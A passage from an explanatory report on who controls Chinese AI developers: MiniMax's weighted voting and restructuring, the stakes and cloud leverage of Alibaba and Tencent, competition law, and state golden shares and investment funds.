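| MiniMax Matrix | 5,000,000 Class A | 67.1% Yan, 32.9% Yun |
| MiniMax Limited | 15 Class B | Yan |

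Alpha EXP alone casts 58% of the votes. On paper, a professional trustee, Trident Trust, owns nearly all of it. MiniMax says in its prospectus that Yan set up the trust for estate planning. The trust deed, which would show how Yan directs the trustee, is not public. But under the listing rules, Alpha EXP's ten-vote shares would lose their extra votes if control over them passed from Yan to someone else. Yun holds her Class B shares through a similar trust.

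MiniMax adopted the two share classes in July 2023, when Yan had about 46% of the company and Yun 5%. By then it had agreed three funding rounds and was about to close a fourth. It later raised more than $1.1 billion in three further rounds, at valuations of up to $4.2 billion. If every share had carried one vote, Yan would have had about 28% of the votes going into the listing, roughly what Zhipu's founders have now.

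He gave up some votes beforehand. In mid-2025 his companies held about 100 million shares, nearly all of them Class B. That September, one of these companies, with 20.9 million shares, became the vehicle for employees' shares. Those shares now carry one vote each. An independent trustee holds them and, until they pass to staff, must generally abstain on matters that require shareholder approval under the listing rules. Zhipu's chairman, by contrast, casts the votes of its employee partnerships himself.

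### The other shareholders

These are the largest holders that the August circular identifies:

| Holder | Economic interest | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 22.2% | 69.1% |
| Alibaba | 11.4% | 3.7% |
| Employee trust | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Luo Yuhao, a founder of the game developer miHoYo | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Two investment vehicles controlled by Colm O'Connell | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Ho Chi Sing, who jointly controls IDG Capital's funds | 4.0% | 1.3% |
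| Yun Yeyi | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Everyone else | 44.9% | 14.5% |

Yun's figures exclude her options on 3.8 million more Class A shares. Among the smaller investors, HSG held 3.8% and Tencent 2.6% before the listing.

The state owns a much smaller share of MiniMax than of Zhipu. The prospectus names funds connected to the insurer China Life, the investment bank CICC, the state broadcaster and Shanghai's state investment company. Together they owned 2.1% of MiniMax before the listing. If they have kept their shares, they now own 1.7% of the company and have about 0.5% of the votes. The state's total share may be larger, because several other Shanghai funds named in the prospectus may also invest public money.

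Before the listing, MiniMax's investors had special rights much like those of Zhipu's investors, including the right to appoint directors. These rights also ended with the listing, and no investor in the prospectus kept a contractual right to a board seat.

The board still includes Chen Yingjie, a managing director in Alibaba's investment department, and Liu Wei, a co-founder of miHoYo. Four of the other seven directors are executives, including Yan and Yun, and three are independent. Yan is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The executives are one short of a majority, but Yan has enough votes to replace Chen or Liu at a shareholders' meeting.

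### When the extra votes don't count

Yan can't use his votes in the same way to choose the independent directors. Chapter 8A of Hong Kong's listing rules, which covers companies with weighted voting rights, gives every share one vote on certain "reserved matters". MiniMax's *Definitions*, a chapter of the prospectus, lists five:

- changing the company's constitution
- changing the rights of a class of shares
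- appointing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditor
- winding up the company voluntarily

On these matters Yan controls 22.65% of the votes. If every share were voted, his votes alone could not block even a resolution that needed three quarters of the vote. But turnout is usually lower, and when fewer than 68% of the shares are voted, he has more than a third of the votes cast.

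The reserved matters do more to protect the company's rules than to limit how Yan runs it. He can elect six of the nine directors without any other shareholder's support, and the board decides which models to build, what to charge and whether to publish a model's weights.

Under Chapter 8A, MiniMax also cannot increase the proportion of ten-vote shares above what it was at the listing, so Yan can't make up for dilution by issuing himself more. Investors with 10% of the shares, counted at one vote each, can call a shareholders' meeting. Alibaba has enough to do this alone, although Yan could defeat any ordinary resolution it proposed, except on a reserved matter.

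A founder's extra votes end permanently if the founder:

- dies
- leaves the board
- becomes, in the exchange's judgement, unable to carry out a director's duties
- no longer meets the exchange's standards for directors
- transfers the shares, or control over their votes, to someone else

Holding the shares through a trust or company does not count as a transfer if the founder keeps both the benefit and the control.

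If Yan died, therefore, nobody would control MiniMax, whereas Liang's heirs could inherit his full control of DeepSeek. Based on the August share count, Yan's heirs and his trust would hold 19% of MiniMax's votes. Yun would have 17%, despite owning about 2% of the shares, and Alibaba almost 10%. Yun would keep her extra votes only while she stayed on the board.

The rule that directors lose their extra votes when they leave the board favours Yan while he is alive. Removing an executive director is not a reserved matter, so he could vote Yun off the board and end her extra votes, which would raise his share of the votes to 73%. Other shareholders can't do the same to him, because he would vote against his own removal. The exchange could still end his extra votes if it found him unfit to be a director.

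Other listing rules can restrict how a controlling shareholder votes on a particular decision. By August MiniMax had used 88% of the authority to issue new shares that shareholders had renewed in June. It called a meeting for 15 September to ask for authority to issue up to 20% more. Because the request came before the next annual meeting, Yan could not vote in favour. With Yan's shares and those of the employee trust excluded, Yun had 22% of the votes that could support the proposal and Alibaba had 13%.

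Shareholders at the same meeting were to vote on raising the limits on MiniMax's dealings with Alibaba's cloud business. This time Alibaba had to abstain, so that it could not approve its own contracts. Yan could still vote, and he had 73% of the remaining votes, enough to decide the outcome himself.

### What happened to MiniMax's VIE?

MiniMax ended its VIE contracts in June 2025, half a year before it listed. The contracts covered Shanghai MiniMax, which held the telecom licence for the group's Chinese apps and websites. Yan and an employee, Pan Lin, were the company's registered owners, but another subsidiary controlled it by contract.

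The reorganisation moved the licensed activity out of the group so that the group could own everything else:

1. In April 2025 Yan and Pan set up a new company, Shanghai Jizhi Wujie, with a subsidiary of its own. Yan owns 99% and Pan 1%.
2. In May an unrelated foreign investor put 20,303 yuan into Shanghai MiniMax for a 1% stake.
3. The group then bought all of Shanghai MiniMax for 9.9 million yuan, and in June it ended the VIE contracts.
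4. Shanghai MiniMax sold the web addresses of two products, the companion app Xingye and the video generator Hailuo, to Yan's new companies, along with two software copyrights. They paid 4.36 million yuan and took over the licensed role.

The foreign investor's tiny stake was probably meant to keep MiniMax outside rules from 2006, which require Commerce Ministry approval when Chinese residents use an offshore company to buy a related domestic one. A company that already has a foreign shareholder is no longer purely domestic, and lawyers often bring one in for this reason. MiniMax's Chinese lawyers advised that it did not need the approval.

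MiniMax now owns all its main operating companies through shares. The group develops the technology and runs the products, while Yan's two companies hold the licences, upload content, and handle routine updates and promotion under a service agreement.

This removes the legal uncertainty of a VIE, but investors also lose the claims that VIE contracts gave them. The listed company has no proxy to vote the shares in Yan's licence-holding companies and no option to buy those companies. If Yan fell out with the shareholders, he would keep the companies, much as Jack Ma kept Alipay. The damage would probably be smaller, because Alipay was a whole business, while Yan's companies provide support services.

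MiniMax says it could buy the same services elsewhere on terms at least as good, and that neither web address is essential. That is plausible for promotion and updates, but a replacement supplier would need its own licence, and Yan's companies would keep the web addresses that Chinese users know. Because Yan is on both sides of the service agreement, the listing rules require an annual spending limit and a yearly review by the independent directors.

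### Why MiniMax could list from the Cayman Islands

MiniMax filed its first listing application on 26 June 2025, the same month it ended its VIE contracts. Regulators therefore reviewed an offshore company that owned its mainland subsidiaries outright. Moonshot still had a VIE in spring 2026 and needed an exemption to keep it.

MiniMax also listed in January, before the securities regulator came to prefer companies based on the mainland. By May, when Moonshot told shareholders that it would dismantle its structure, that preference might have made listing difficult even for a company with an offshore structure and no VIE. The timing fits both explanations, and MiniMax's success is weak evidence that Moonshot could have followed the same route a few months later.

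### How Yan could lose his majority

Issuing new shares would dilute Yan's voting power slowly. MiniMax would have to issue about 413 million new Class A shares, more than it has today, before he held less than half of the votes. He would then control only about 10% of all the shares.

Yan is closer to falling below two thirds of the votes, the minimum Cayman law requires for decisions such as a merger. In July MiniMax also issued HK$6.5 billion of bonds that holders can exchange for 19.4 million shares. If all of them did, Yan would have 67.9% of the votes. If MiniMax also issued all the shares it asked in September for permission to issue, he would have 63.8%.

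A mainland listing could dilute his stake further. Lei Diwang's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing one in addition to its Hong Kong listing.

Yan would lose control much faster by selling his own shares, because each Class B share loses nine votes when he sells it. He would lose his majority after selling about 37.5 million Class B shares, roughly half of those he holds.

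Yan can't sell shares yet because MiniMax listed as a "pre-commercial" company, which required its founders to keep their shares for two years. This category is for companies whose revenue is too low for the exchange's normal technology listing. But MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79 million, well above the HK$250 million (about $32 million) that the exchange requires. The "P" for pre-commercial is also gone from MiniMax's stock name, which suggests that the exchange has lifted the designation. If so, the founders could be free to sell as early as January 2027, a year sooner than first planned.

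## What power do Alibaba and Tencent gain from their stakes?

Alibaba runs shopping sites and China's largest public cloud, and Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat. Both own shares in several model developers, but neither can outvote the founders of DeepSeek or MiniMax, and their stakes in Zhipu are small. Alibaba's power over Moonshot is less certain, because it once owned more than a third of the company and its current stake is not public. Alibaba's best-documented power comes from selling computing to MiniMax.

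The table shows each group's known share of the four companies' capital.

| Developer | Date | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | March 2024 | About 36% | None known |
| Moonshot | November 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| MiniMax | December 2025 | 13.7% | 2.6% |
| MiniMax | January 2026, at listing | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| MiniMax | August 2026 | 11.4% | About 2.1% |
| Zhipu | December 2025 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
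| Zhipu | November 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | None known | About 3% |
| DeepSeek | November 2026 | None known | 4.0% |

The January figures for MiniMax come from Caixin Global (2026). Tencent's latest figures for MiniMax and Zhipu assume that Tencent has not traded shares in either company since the listings. Alibaba bought more MiniMax shares in the offering itself, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). The 12.5% figure seems to exclude that purchase, because by August Alibaba held roughly 1.5 million more shares than before the listing.

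Duoxiang Network holds Alibaba's Zhipu shares and belongs on paper to four senior Alibaba figures. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) explains that the group holds some of its investments through VIEs that its managers own on paper, so Duoxiang's stake is probably Alibaba's own. The payments company Ant Group holds another 3.3% of Zhipu. Alibaba owns a third of Ant, which adds an indirect interest of about 1.1%, but it treats Ant as an investment and not as a subsidiary.

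Tencent got no votes from its largest investment in an AI developer, DeepSeek. It has reportedly put 20 billion yuan into the company through partnerships that Liang runs, a hundred times what it paid for its Zhipu stake. TMTPost's *腾讯买出了AI半壁江山* puts the cost of the Zhipu stake at 200 million yuan and Tencent's MiniMax stake at $50 million.

### Alibaba's 36% of Moonshot

Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot in the year to March 2024 for preferred shares amounting to about 36% of the company, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). Those figures value Moonshot at about $2.2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion reported for the February 2024 round. Alibaba may have bought some shares earlier at a lower price, or the 36% may exclude shares reserved for staff.

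Just under half of the $0.8 billion came as cloud computing credits, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, which reproduces a May 2024 Financial Times report. Microsoft and Amazon had also invested in AI developers that agreed to spend the money on the investor's cloud, but they transferred the cash first. Alibaba put the money in an escrow account, from which it could count Moonshot's spending as revenue, and Moonshot never received the cash.

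An investor that pays in computing credits gets shares for less than they appear to cost. For example, if Alibaba gave $390 million in credits and each dollar's worth of computing cost it 70 cents to provide, the credits would cost it $273 million. Alibaba also had a reason to use its chips quickly, because they would lose value when Nvidia released new ones that American export rules barred Alibaba from buying.

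Moonshot may still have got the better deal. A Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that "providing compute is actually more valuable than cash", since few companies could offer a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips. But credits, unlike cash, tied Moonshot to one supplier until it used them up.

Later funding rounds diluted Alibaba's 36% stake in Moonshot AI. The next table uses funding amounts and valuations from Sacra, except for the mid-2024 valuation of $3 billion, which comes from Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI* (2024). The table assumes that each valuation included the new money and that Alibaba bought none of the new shares.

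| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Alibaba's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | 36% |
| Mid-2024 | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | 32% |
| December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion | 29% |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 26% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | 23% |

Alibaba bought some of the new shares. Sacra names it among the investors in December 2025, and *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba joined several later rounds for undisclosed amounts. If it had taken its full share of every round, it would still have 36%. But the table leaves out new shares for employees and any round that Sacra does not list, either of which would lower the figure. A reasonable guess is that Alibaba holds between 20% and 30%, worth at least $7 billion at July's valuation.

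That could mean Alibaba owns more of Moonshot than Yang Zhilin does. The figures in the Recurrent.ai dispute suggest that Yang and the other original holders together owned roughly 20% in June.

In 2024, Alibaba's stake may also have let it veto decisions that need two thirds of the votes. Blocking such a decision takes more than a third of the votes, so 36% would be enough but 32% would not. If every share had one vote, Alibaba would have lost this veto in the next funding round unless it bought enough new shares. If Yang held shares with ten votes each, Alibaba may never have had the veto.

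Tencent invested in Moonshot after Alibaba had acquired its 36% stake. Pandaily listed Tencent among the new investors in the mid-2024 round, although *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026) calls it one of the company's earliest backers. Even if Tencent had supplied all the money in that round, it would have owned about 10% of Moonshot.

### What the preferred shares carry

Preferred shares give an investor contractual rights as well as votes. These rights matter most to a minority investor, whom the majority could otherwise outvote on every decision. Moonshot's agreements with Alibaba and Tencent are not public, but the other developers' prospectuses show which rights their investors had.

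| Usual right | What it does | What is documented |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Lets the investor choose a director | MiniMax and Zhipu investors had nomination rights before listing |
| Vetoes | Require the investor's consent to, for example, new shares or a sale | No veto held by Alibaba or Tencent is public |
| Information | Gives access to accounts and budgets | Zhipu investors had it before listing |
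| First refusal | Lets the investor buy new shares, or shares that another holder wants to sell, before outsiders can | Zhipu investors had it for new shares |
| Buy-back | Makes the company repurchase the shares if, for example, it fails to list in time | Zhipu investors had it; Caixin reported that Moonshot's offshore investors did too |
| Payment first | Returns the investor's money before ordinary shareholders get anything | Zhipu investors had it |

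Alibaba probably had most of these rights at Moonshot, because a lead investor that puts in $0.8 billion would normally insist on them. The veto would come closest to control, because it would let Alibaba stop Moonshot from raising money from a rival or selling itself, whatever the size of Alibaba's stake. It would not let Alibaba force Moonshot to train a particular model or dismiss Yang.

These rights will probably end when Moonshot lists, as they did at MiniMax and Zhipu, because Hong Kong generally requires companies to cancel such privileges. Alibaba would then rely on its votes. In a mainland joint stock company with one vote per share, a 23% stake could block a major resolution if fewer than about 70% of the shares were voted. Alibaba's formal power therefore depends heavily on whether Yang gets extra votes in the new company.

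The listing documents should resolve some of this uncertainty. If Alibaba still holds at least 30% of the votes, the prospectus will probably have to name it as a controlling shareholder.

### What "significant influence" means

Accountants distinguish control from significant influence, which is the ability to affect a company's financial and operating policies without being able to decide them. Under the American accounting rules that Alibaba follows, an investor with at least 20% of the votes is presumed to have significant influence, and an investor with less is presumed not to, unless the evidence shows otherwise. That evidence can include board seats, a part in policy decisions, large transactions between the two companies, exchanges of managers and the company's dependence on the investor's technology.

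If Alibaba controlled Moonshot, it would have to include all of Moonshot's revenue and losses in its own accounts. If it had only significant influence, it would normally use the equity method, under which an investor that owns 36% of a company books 36% of its profit or loss. But Alibaba applies this method only to common stock or shares that are common stock in substance. It carries other investments at fair value, or at cost adjusted for price changes in new transactions.

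Preferred shares often fail the "in substance" test because their owner does not share losses as an ordinary shareholder does. If Moonshot had been sold for $1 billion in 2024, an ordinary shareholder with 36% would have received $360 million. Alibaba would have received $800 million if it had the right to its money back first and no other investor ranked equally.

Alibaba calls its stake in Moonshot "a preferred stock investment", which suggests that it does not use the equity method for it. This is weak evidence about Alibaba's influence, because the type of share can rule out the equity method even for an investor with a board seat, a veto and a third of the votes. It does imply that Alibaba did not think it controlled Moonshot.

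The accounting treatment also affects Alibaba's profits. Moonshot's losses would reduce them every quarter under the equity method, while the alternatives can produce a gain when a new funding round is priced higher. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that gains on the group's equity investments lifted its net income, but does not break down those gains by company.

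In May 2026, Alibaba named Ant as its only "significant investment". Hong Kong's rules apply that term mainly to holdings worth at least 5% of the investor's total assets. Moonshot was left out because Alibaba's stake in it is small relative to Alibaba's total assets, so the omission isn't evidence of how much influence Alibaba has over Moonshot.

### Computing, hosting and distribution

Alibaba holds only 3.7% of MiniMax's votes, but MiniMax depends heavily on its cloud services. MiniMax bought $40,000 of services from Alibaba Cloud in 2022 and $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax's full-year 2025 revenue was $79 million.

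In August 2026 MiniMax asked its shareholders to raise the annual spending limits in its contract with Alibaba Cloud. According to TechNode, the limits would rise from $115 million to $300 million for 2026, from $125 million to $400 million for 2027, and from $135 million to $500 million for 2028. MiniMax does not have to spend that much, but the new 2026 limit is almost four times its 2025 revenue and only 1.3% of Alibaba's cloud revenue in its last financial year. MiniMax would therefore have far more to lose than Alibaba if the relationship broke down.

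A cloud supplier can raise prices, put another customer first when chips are short, or decline to renew a contract, all without a shareholders' vote. One person familiar with the early deals told the Financial Times that developers had less power to negotiate cloud prices because they also relied on their cloud suppliers for investment. A developer can protect itself by spreading its work over several clouds, but moving a large training run takes time, and a rival cloud may have no spare chips.

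MiniMax's contracts with Alibaba are public only because Alibaba owns so much of the company. Hong Kong's rules generally treat a holder of 10% or more as a connected party, whose dealings with the company need disclosure and sometimes a shareholder vote. Tencent holds less than 10% of both MiniMax and Zhipu, so any cloud contracts it has with them can stay private. Alibaba's stake in MiniMax could soon fall below 10% too. In the same August circular, MiniMax asked for permission to issue up to 20% more shares. If it issued them all and Alibaba bought none, Alibaba's stake would fall to about 9.5%.

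Alibaba also has some influence over MiniMax as a customer, because MiniMax has agreed to supply its models to Alibaba's businesses until the end of 2028.

Tencent's strength is distribution. CNA's *China's AI race is heating up. Can Tencent hold its ground?* (2026) describes WeChat's reach as an advantage over rivals and start-ups. A developer whose product was available inside WeChat would reach users it could not afford to win through advertising. The social network Xiaohongshu has used this kind of reach to acquire shares. People with knowledge of its deals told the Financial Times that it offered developers promotion in its app in exchange for equity.

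A group can form these ties without owning shares. Tencent put DeepSeek's R1 model into its Yuanbao chatbot and began testing it in WeChat's search in February 2025, more than a year before it invested in DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so Tencent could run R1 on its own servers without DeepSeek's help. A developer that publishes its weights can therefore get its model into a large app more easily, but it has less power to bargain over the terms.

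### Do the two groups control the developers?

Yan Junjie had about 75% of MiniMax's votes when Yicai Global published *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, so the article is wrong to call Alibaba and Tencent controlling shareholders.

Founders' votes also rule out shareholder control at DeepSeek, but the argument is weaker for Zhipu and Moonshot. Although Zhipu's founders have only about 27%, Alibaba, Ant and Tencent together own about 6%, which is too little to control the company. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how its votes are divided, and Alibaba could be its largest shareholder. The claim that Alibaba and Tencent control the developers is therefore wrong for three of them and unproven for Moonshot.

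Both groups also build models that compete with those of the companies they own shares in. Alibaba released three updates to its Qwen models in the three months before its May 2026 report, and its Qwen app has competed with Kimi since November 2025. Tencent has its Hunyuan models and Yuanbao app. This competition gives the founders a good reason to guard their independence, but it does not show that the groups lack control, because large companies often run competing teams. Chen Yingjie, the Alibaba manager on MiniMax's board, can see the plans of a company that competes with Qwen, though a director has a duty to act in MiniMax's interests.

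Alibaba's and Tencent's investments in many competing developers are better evidence that they were not trying to run any one of them. Fortune (2024) reported that Alibaba led a MiniMax round soon after leading Moonshot's, even though the two companies were competing to build similar chatbots. According to Chen, Alibaba also invested in Zhipu, Baichuan and 01.AI. TMTPost reported that Tencent invested in Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun before it joined DeepSeek's first round. By investing in so many rivals, both groups gain whichever one succeeds, and Alibaba can sell computing to all of them.

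A minority stake can still be the first step toward control. Alibaba says in its 2026 annual report that it sometimes starts with a small investment, then does business with the company, and may later buy all of it. Its recent record makes a takeover less likely. Chen describes a shift away from takeovers after Alibaba paid HK$28 billion for control of the supermarket chain Sun Art in 2020 and sold its entire stake for HK$13.1 billion four years later. Yang would also have to agree to a sale or be outvoted.

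### Competition review

China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers minority investments only if they give the buyer control or decisive influence, alone or with others. A veto over a company's budget, business plan or senior appointments can be enough. The agreements that would show whether Alibaba gained such influence over Moonshot are private, and no competition ruling on either group's stakes in the four developers is publicly known.

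Revenue thresholds probably kept most of these deals out of compulsory review. Companies generally have to notify the regulator of a deal only if at least two of them each had more than 800 million yuan of revenue in China the previous year. Moonshot launched Kimi in October 2023, so it had hardly any revenue when Alibaba invested. Even in 2025, MiniMax's worldwide revenue was only about 550 million yuan. But if two large groups took joint control of a developer, their own revenues could meet the threshold, however small the developer was.

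In December 2020 the regulator fined Alibaba and China Literature, Tencent's publishing subsidiary, 500,000 yuan each for failing to notify it of earlier acquisitions. According to the Financial Times, the crackdown that followed pushed Alibaba to sell stakes in other internet companies. In July 2021 the regulator stopped Tencent from merging Huya and Douyu, two game-streaming companies in which it already had large stakes. The regulator found that Tencent controlled Huya alone and Douyu jointly with others, and that a merger would remove the competition between the two companies.

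That decision is the closest precedent for a group that wanted to merge two developers it has invested in, or merge one with its own model business. Since 2022 the law has also expressly allowed the regulator to demand a filing for a deal below the revenue thresholds if the deal might restrict competition, so a developer's low sales would not exempt such a merger from review.

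## Can the state steer a developer with a small stake?

A 1% stake can give the Chinese state real power over a company, but only if the company's articles or a contract attach a board seat or a veto to the stake. Without such rights, the other shareholders can almost always outvote the state. State vehicles hold stakes of this kind in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Weibo. No public record shows one in DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax, although state-linked funds have bought shares in all four.

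### How a special management share works

The state first used special management shares, or golden shares, in media companies. According to the NZ Herald, they have been a common way for the state to influence private news and content companies since 2015. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote them into the rules for online news. The rules cover only providers that meet certain conditions and leave the details to later measures. *China's Use of Golden Shares*, a post by Sayari, a firm that sells ownership data, instead describes them as an order to all online news providers.

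A small company belonging to the China Internet Investment Fund usually holds the stake. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the finance ministry set up the fund in 2016 with a target of 100 billion yuan (Yang and Goh, 2021).

State investment vehicles buy about 1% of a licence-holding mainland subsidiary rather than shares in the listed or offshore parent. At the social network Weibo, that subsidiary is Beijing Weimeng, which holds the group's internet content licence. Weibo's Hong Kong listing document shows that four employees own 99% of Weimeng and a state vehicle owns 1%. The employees are nominees in a VIE structure, so the offshore group directs their votes. It can't direct the state vehicle's votes, and the 1% stake came with the right to appoint one of Weimeng's three directors.

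The power of that seat depends on which decisions need the director's consent. Angela Zhang, a law scholar quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says the stakes in Weibo's parent Sina and in ByteDance let the government appoint a director and veto important corporate decisions. Sayari (2026) says golden shares can also give the state control over content and major investments. The clauses are rarely public, so outsiders usually can't tell exactly which decisions a veto covers.

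### ByteDance, 2021

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. On 30 April 2021, its subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology sold a 1% stake in itself to WangTouZhongWen. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021), three state bodies owned the buyer: the China Internet Investment Fund, the state broadcaster China Media Group and the Beijing city government's investment arm. The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, whom the South China Morning Post describes as a government official.

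The state paid 2 million yuan for its stake, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole subsidiary at 200 million yuan, or about $31 million, even though it held licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The low price is less surprising for a company controlled by contract, because its shareholders have usually signed away the profits. Either way, the state is unlikely to have bought the stake for the return.

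ByteDance said at the time that the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China and held some of the licences they needed. In May 2022 it renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service. A person with knowledge of the discussions told The Information that the company wanted to reduce confusion between the subsidiary and its offshore parent. A corporate chart described by Fortune (2023) shows the state's 1% stake in this subsidiary, which is linked to the parent only by contract. A spokesperson told Fortune that the subsidiary had never been the parent company.

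ByteDance's account fits the records as a description of legal rights. A director of one subsidiary has no vote at the Cayman parent or at TikTok. But Douyin is ByteDance's main source of money, so a veto in a company that holds its licences would matter to the parent even if it covered nothing else. The account also leaves out any influence officials have without using the board seat.

### Alibaba, Tencent and a truck-hailing platform

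In January 2023 a CAC-linked vehicle took a 1% stake in Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary, and the subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo. Two people involved told the NZ Herald that CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser, UCWeb. The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reports that another of the internet fund's vehicles paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of Shenzhen Yayue, a Tencent subsidiary.

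Alibaba disclosed more about state ownership in February 2024, after questions from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Discloses More Chinese State Ownership in Business Units* (2024) reports that Chinese state-owned enterprises or foreign sovereign wealth funds partly owned more than a dozen of its entities. That number includes foreign governments' funds, and a state-owned enterprise may simply be a partner in a joint venture, so it is not a count of golden shares.

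The practice has also spread beyond media. The China Project's *China may be taking influential stakes in more U.S.-listed companies*, relaying a Reuters report, names Manbang, a truck-hailing platform that holds large amounts of transport and user data. A developer with a popular chatbot also holds a lot of user data, so the regulator may seek a stake in it even if it runs no news service.

### The National AI Industry Investment Fund

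The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a shareholder in DeepSeek, belongs to a different part of the state. The industry and finance ministries launched it in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, then about $8.2 billion. *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (Global Times, 2025) names two contributors: a Shanghai investment company and the third phase of the state chip fund known as the Big Fund. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (战投观察, 2026), a survey of three national funds, reports that the Big Fund supplied 60 billion yuan as the only limited partner. The Shanghai company must then be the general partner, with about 0.1% of the capital.

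The fund has a 13-year life and can invest only in AI. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) describes its mandate as the whole AI industry, whereas earlier state money had concentrated on chips. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that the fund would invest in early-stage projects.

Its known purchases only partly match that aim. The fund has never published a list, but 战投观察 found about 16 investments in registry entries and news reports up to October 2026. They include:

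| Company | Business | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Language models | Led a round of more than $3.5 billion; its own share not given |
| Kling AI | Video generation, part of Kuaishou | 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80% |
| Chaitin | AI security | 8.95% |
| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81% |

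DeepSeek and Moonshot were already worth tens of billions of dollars when the fund invested. After 21 months, the disclosed amounts totaled about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund's money.

The Moonshot entry matters most for control but is the least certain, because it rests on an industry newsletter and Moonshot's registry entry may omit the fund. If the fund had supplied the entire $3.5 billion at the reported valuation of $35 billion, it would own 10%. But a lead investor usually negotiates the round's terms, so the fund may have obtained contractual rights that its percentage doesn't reflect.

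### What less than 1% can do in law

The national fund's 0.39% of DeepSeek cannot change the result of a vote, but it does give the fund a shareholder's legal rights. Under the Company Law, several of these rights depend on the type of company:

| Right | Limited liability company | Joint stock company |
|---|---|---|
| Read minutes and financial reports | Any shareholder | Any shareholder |
| Ask to inspect account books and vouchers | Any shareholder | 3%, held for 180 days |
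| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Any shareholder | 1%, held for 180 days |
| Buy a proportionate part of new capital first | Any shareholder, unless all agree otherwise | Only if the articles or a shareholders' resolution grant it |
| Ask a court to cancel an improperly passed resolution | Any shareholder | Any shareholder |

DeepSeek is still a limited liability company, so the national fund, unlike the investors in Liang's partnerships, can ask to see its account books. DeepSeek can refuse if it reasonably believes the fund has an improper purpose, and the fund could then go to court.

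The fund would lose most of this advantage when DeepSeek became a joint stock company, before any listing. Its stake would then be too small for it to demand to see the company's books or sue the directors, unless other shareholders joined it or DeepSeek's articles set a lower threshold. Any lasting influence would have to come from a contract or from the ministries behind the fund.

The stake's value as a signal is harder to judge. Banks, customers and local officials take a national fund's name on the shareholder register as a sign that Beijing approves of the company. DeepSeek made an exception for the fund by letting it hold shares directly, which suggests that the company wanted it in the round or found it hard to refuse. But the fund's own rules may simply have kept it out of partnerships.

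### What local governments ask for

Most state money reaches technology companies through less prominent funds. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the data provider Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. A founder raising yuan would now have to make an effort to avoid state money, so its presence alone is weak evidence of who controls a company.

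A local government typically becomes a limited partner in a professionally managed fund and asks the manager to invest some multiple of the government's contribution locally. If a city puts 300 million yuan into a 1 billion yuan fund and sets the multiple at 1.5, the manager must invest 450 million yuan locally. A company from elsewhere often counts if it opens a subsidiary in the city. Zhipu's subsidiaries in Tianjin and Beijing, whose registered capital matched the sums local funds invested, would fit such a condition.

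Local governments also invest directly and bargain with the company. In 2020 investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to pay 7 billion yuan for 24.1% of the China business of NIO, an electric-car maker that was short of cash. NIO agreed to base that business in Hefei. According to NIO's filings, the investors could demand their money back with 8.5% compound interest if the business did not go public within five years. After five years NIO would have owed about 10.5 billion yuan.

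Buy-back rights are popular with state investors partly because officials can face blame for losing public money. They also give a small shareholder influence beyond its votes. A mainland company can't easily buy back its own shares, so investors often make the founder personally liable for the buy-back as well. The founder then has to listen to even a 2% shareholder when the deadline approaches and the company needs an extension.

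The central government has tried to limit the local bargaining. In January 2025 the State Council's General Office told governments not to set up funds to attract businesses, and encouraged them to lower or drop the local-investment multiple. It also said officials should not judge a fund by the loss on a single project, which weakens one reason for demanding buy-backs.

### Do state investors change the firms they back?

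The best experiment on the subject tested what private fund managers expect from the state. For *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked managers in China to rate invented profiles of possible investors with randomly assigned government ties. The managers had reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real investors. The participating managers and investors accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets.

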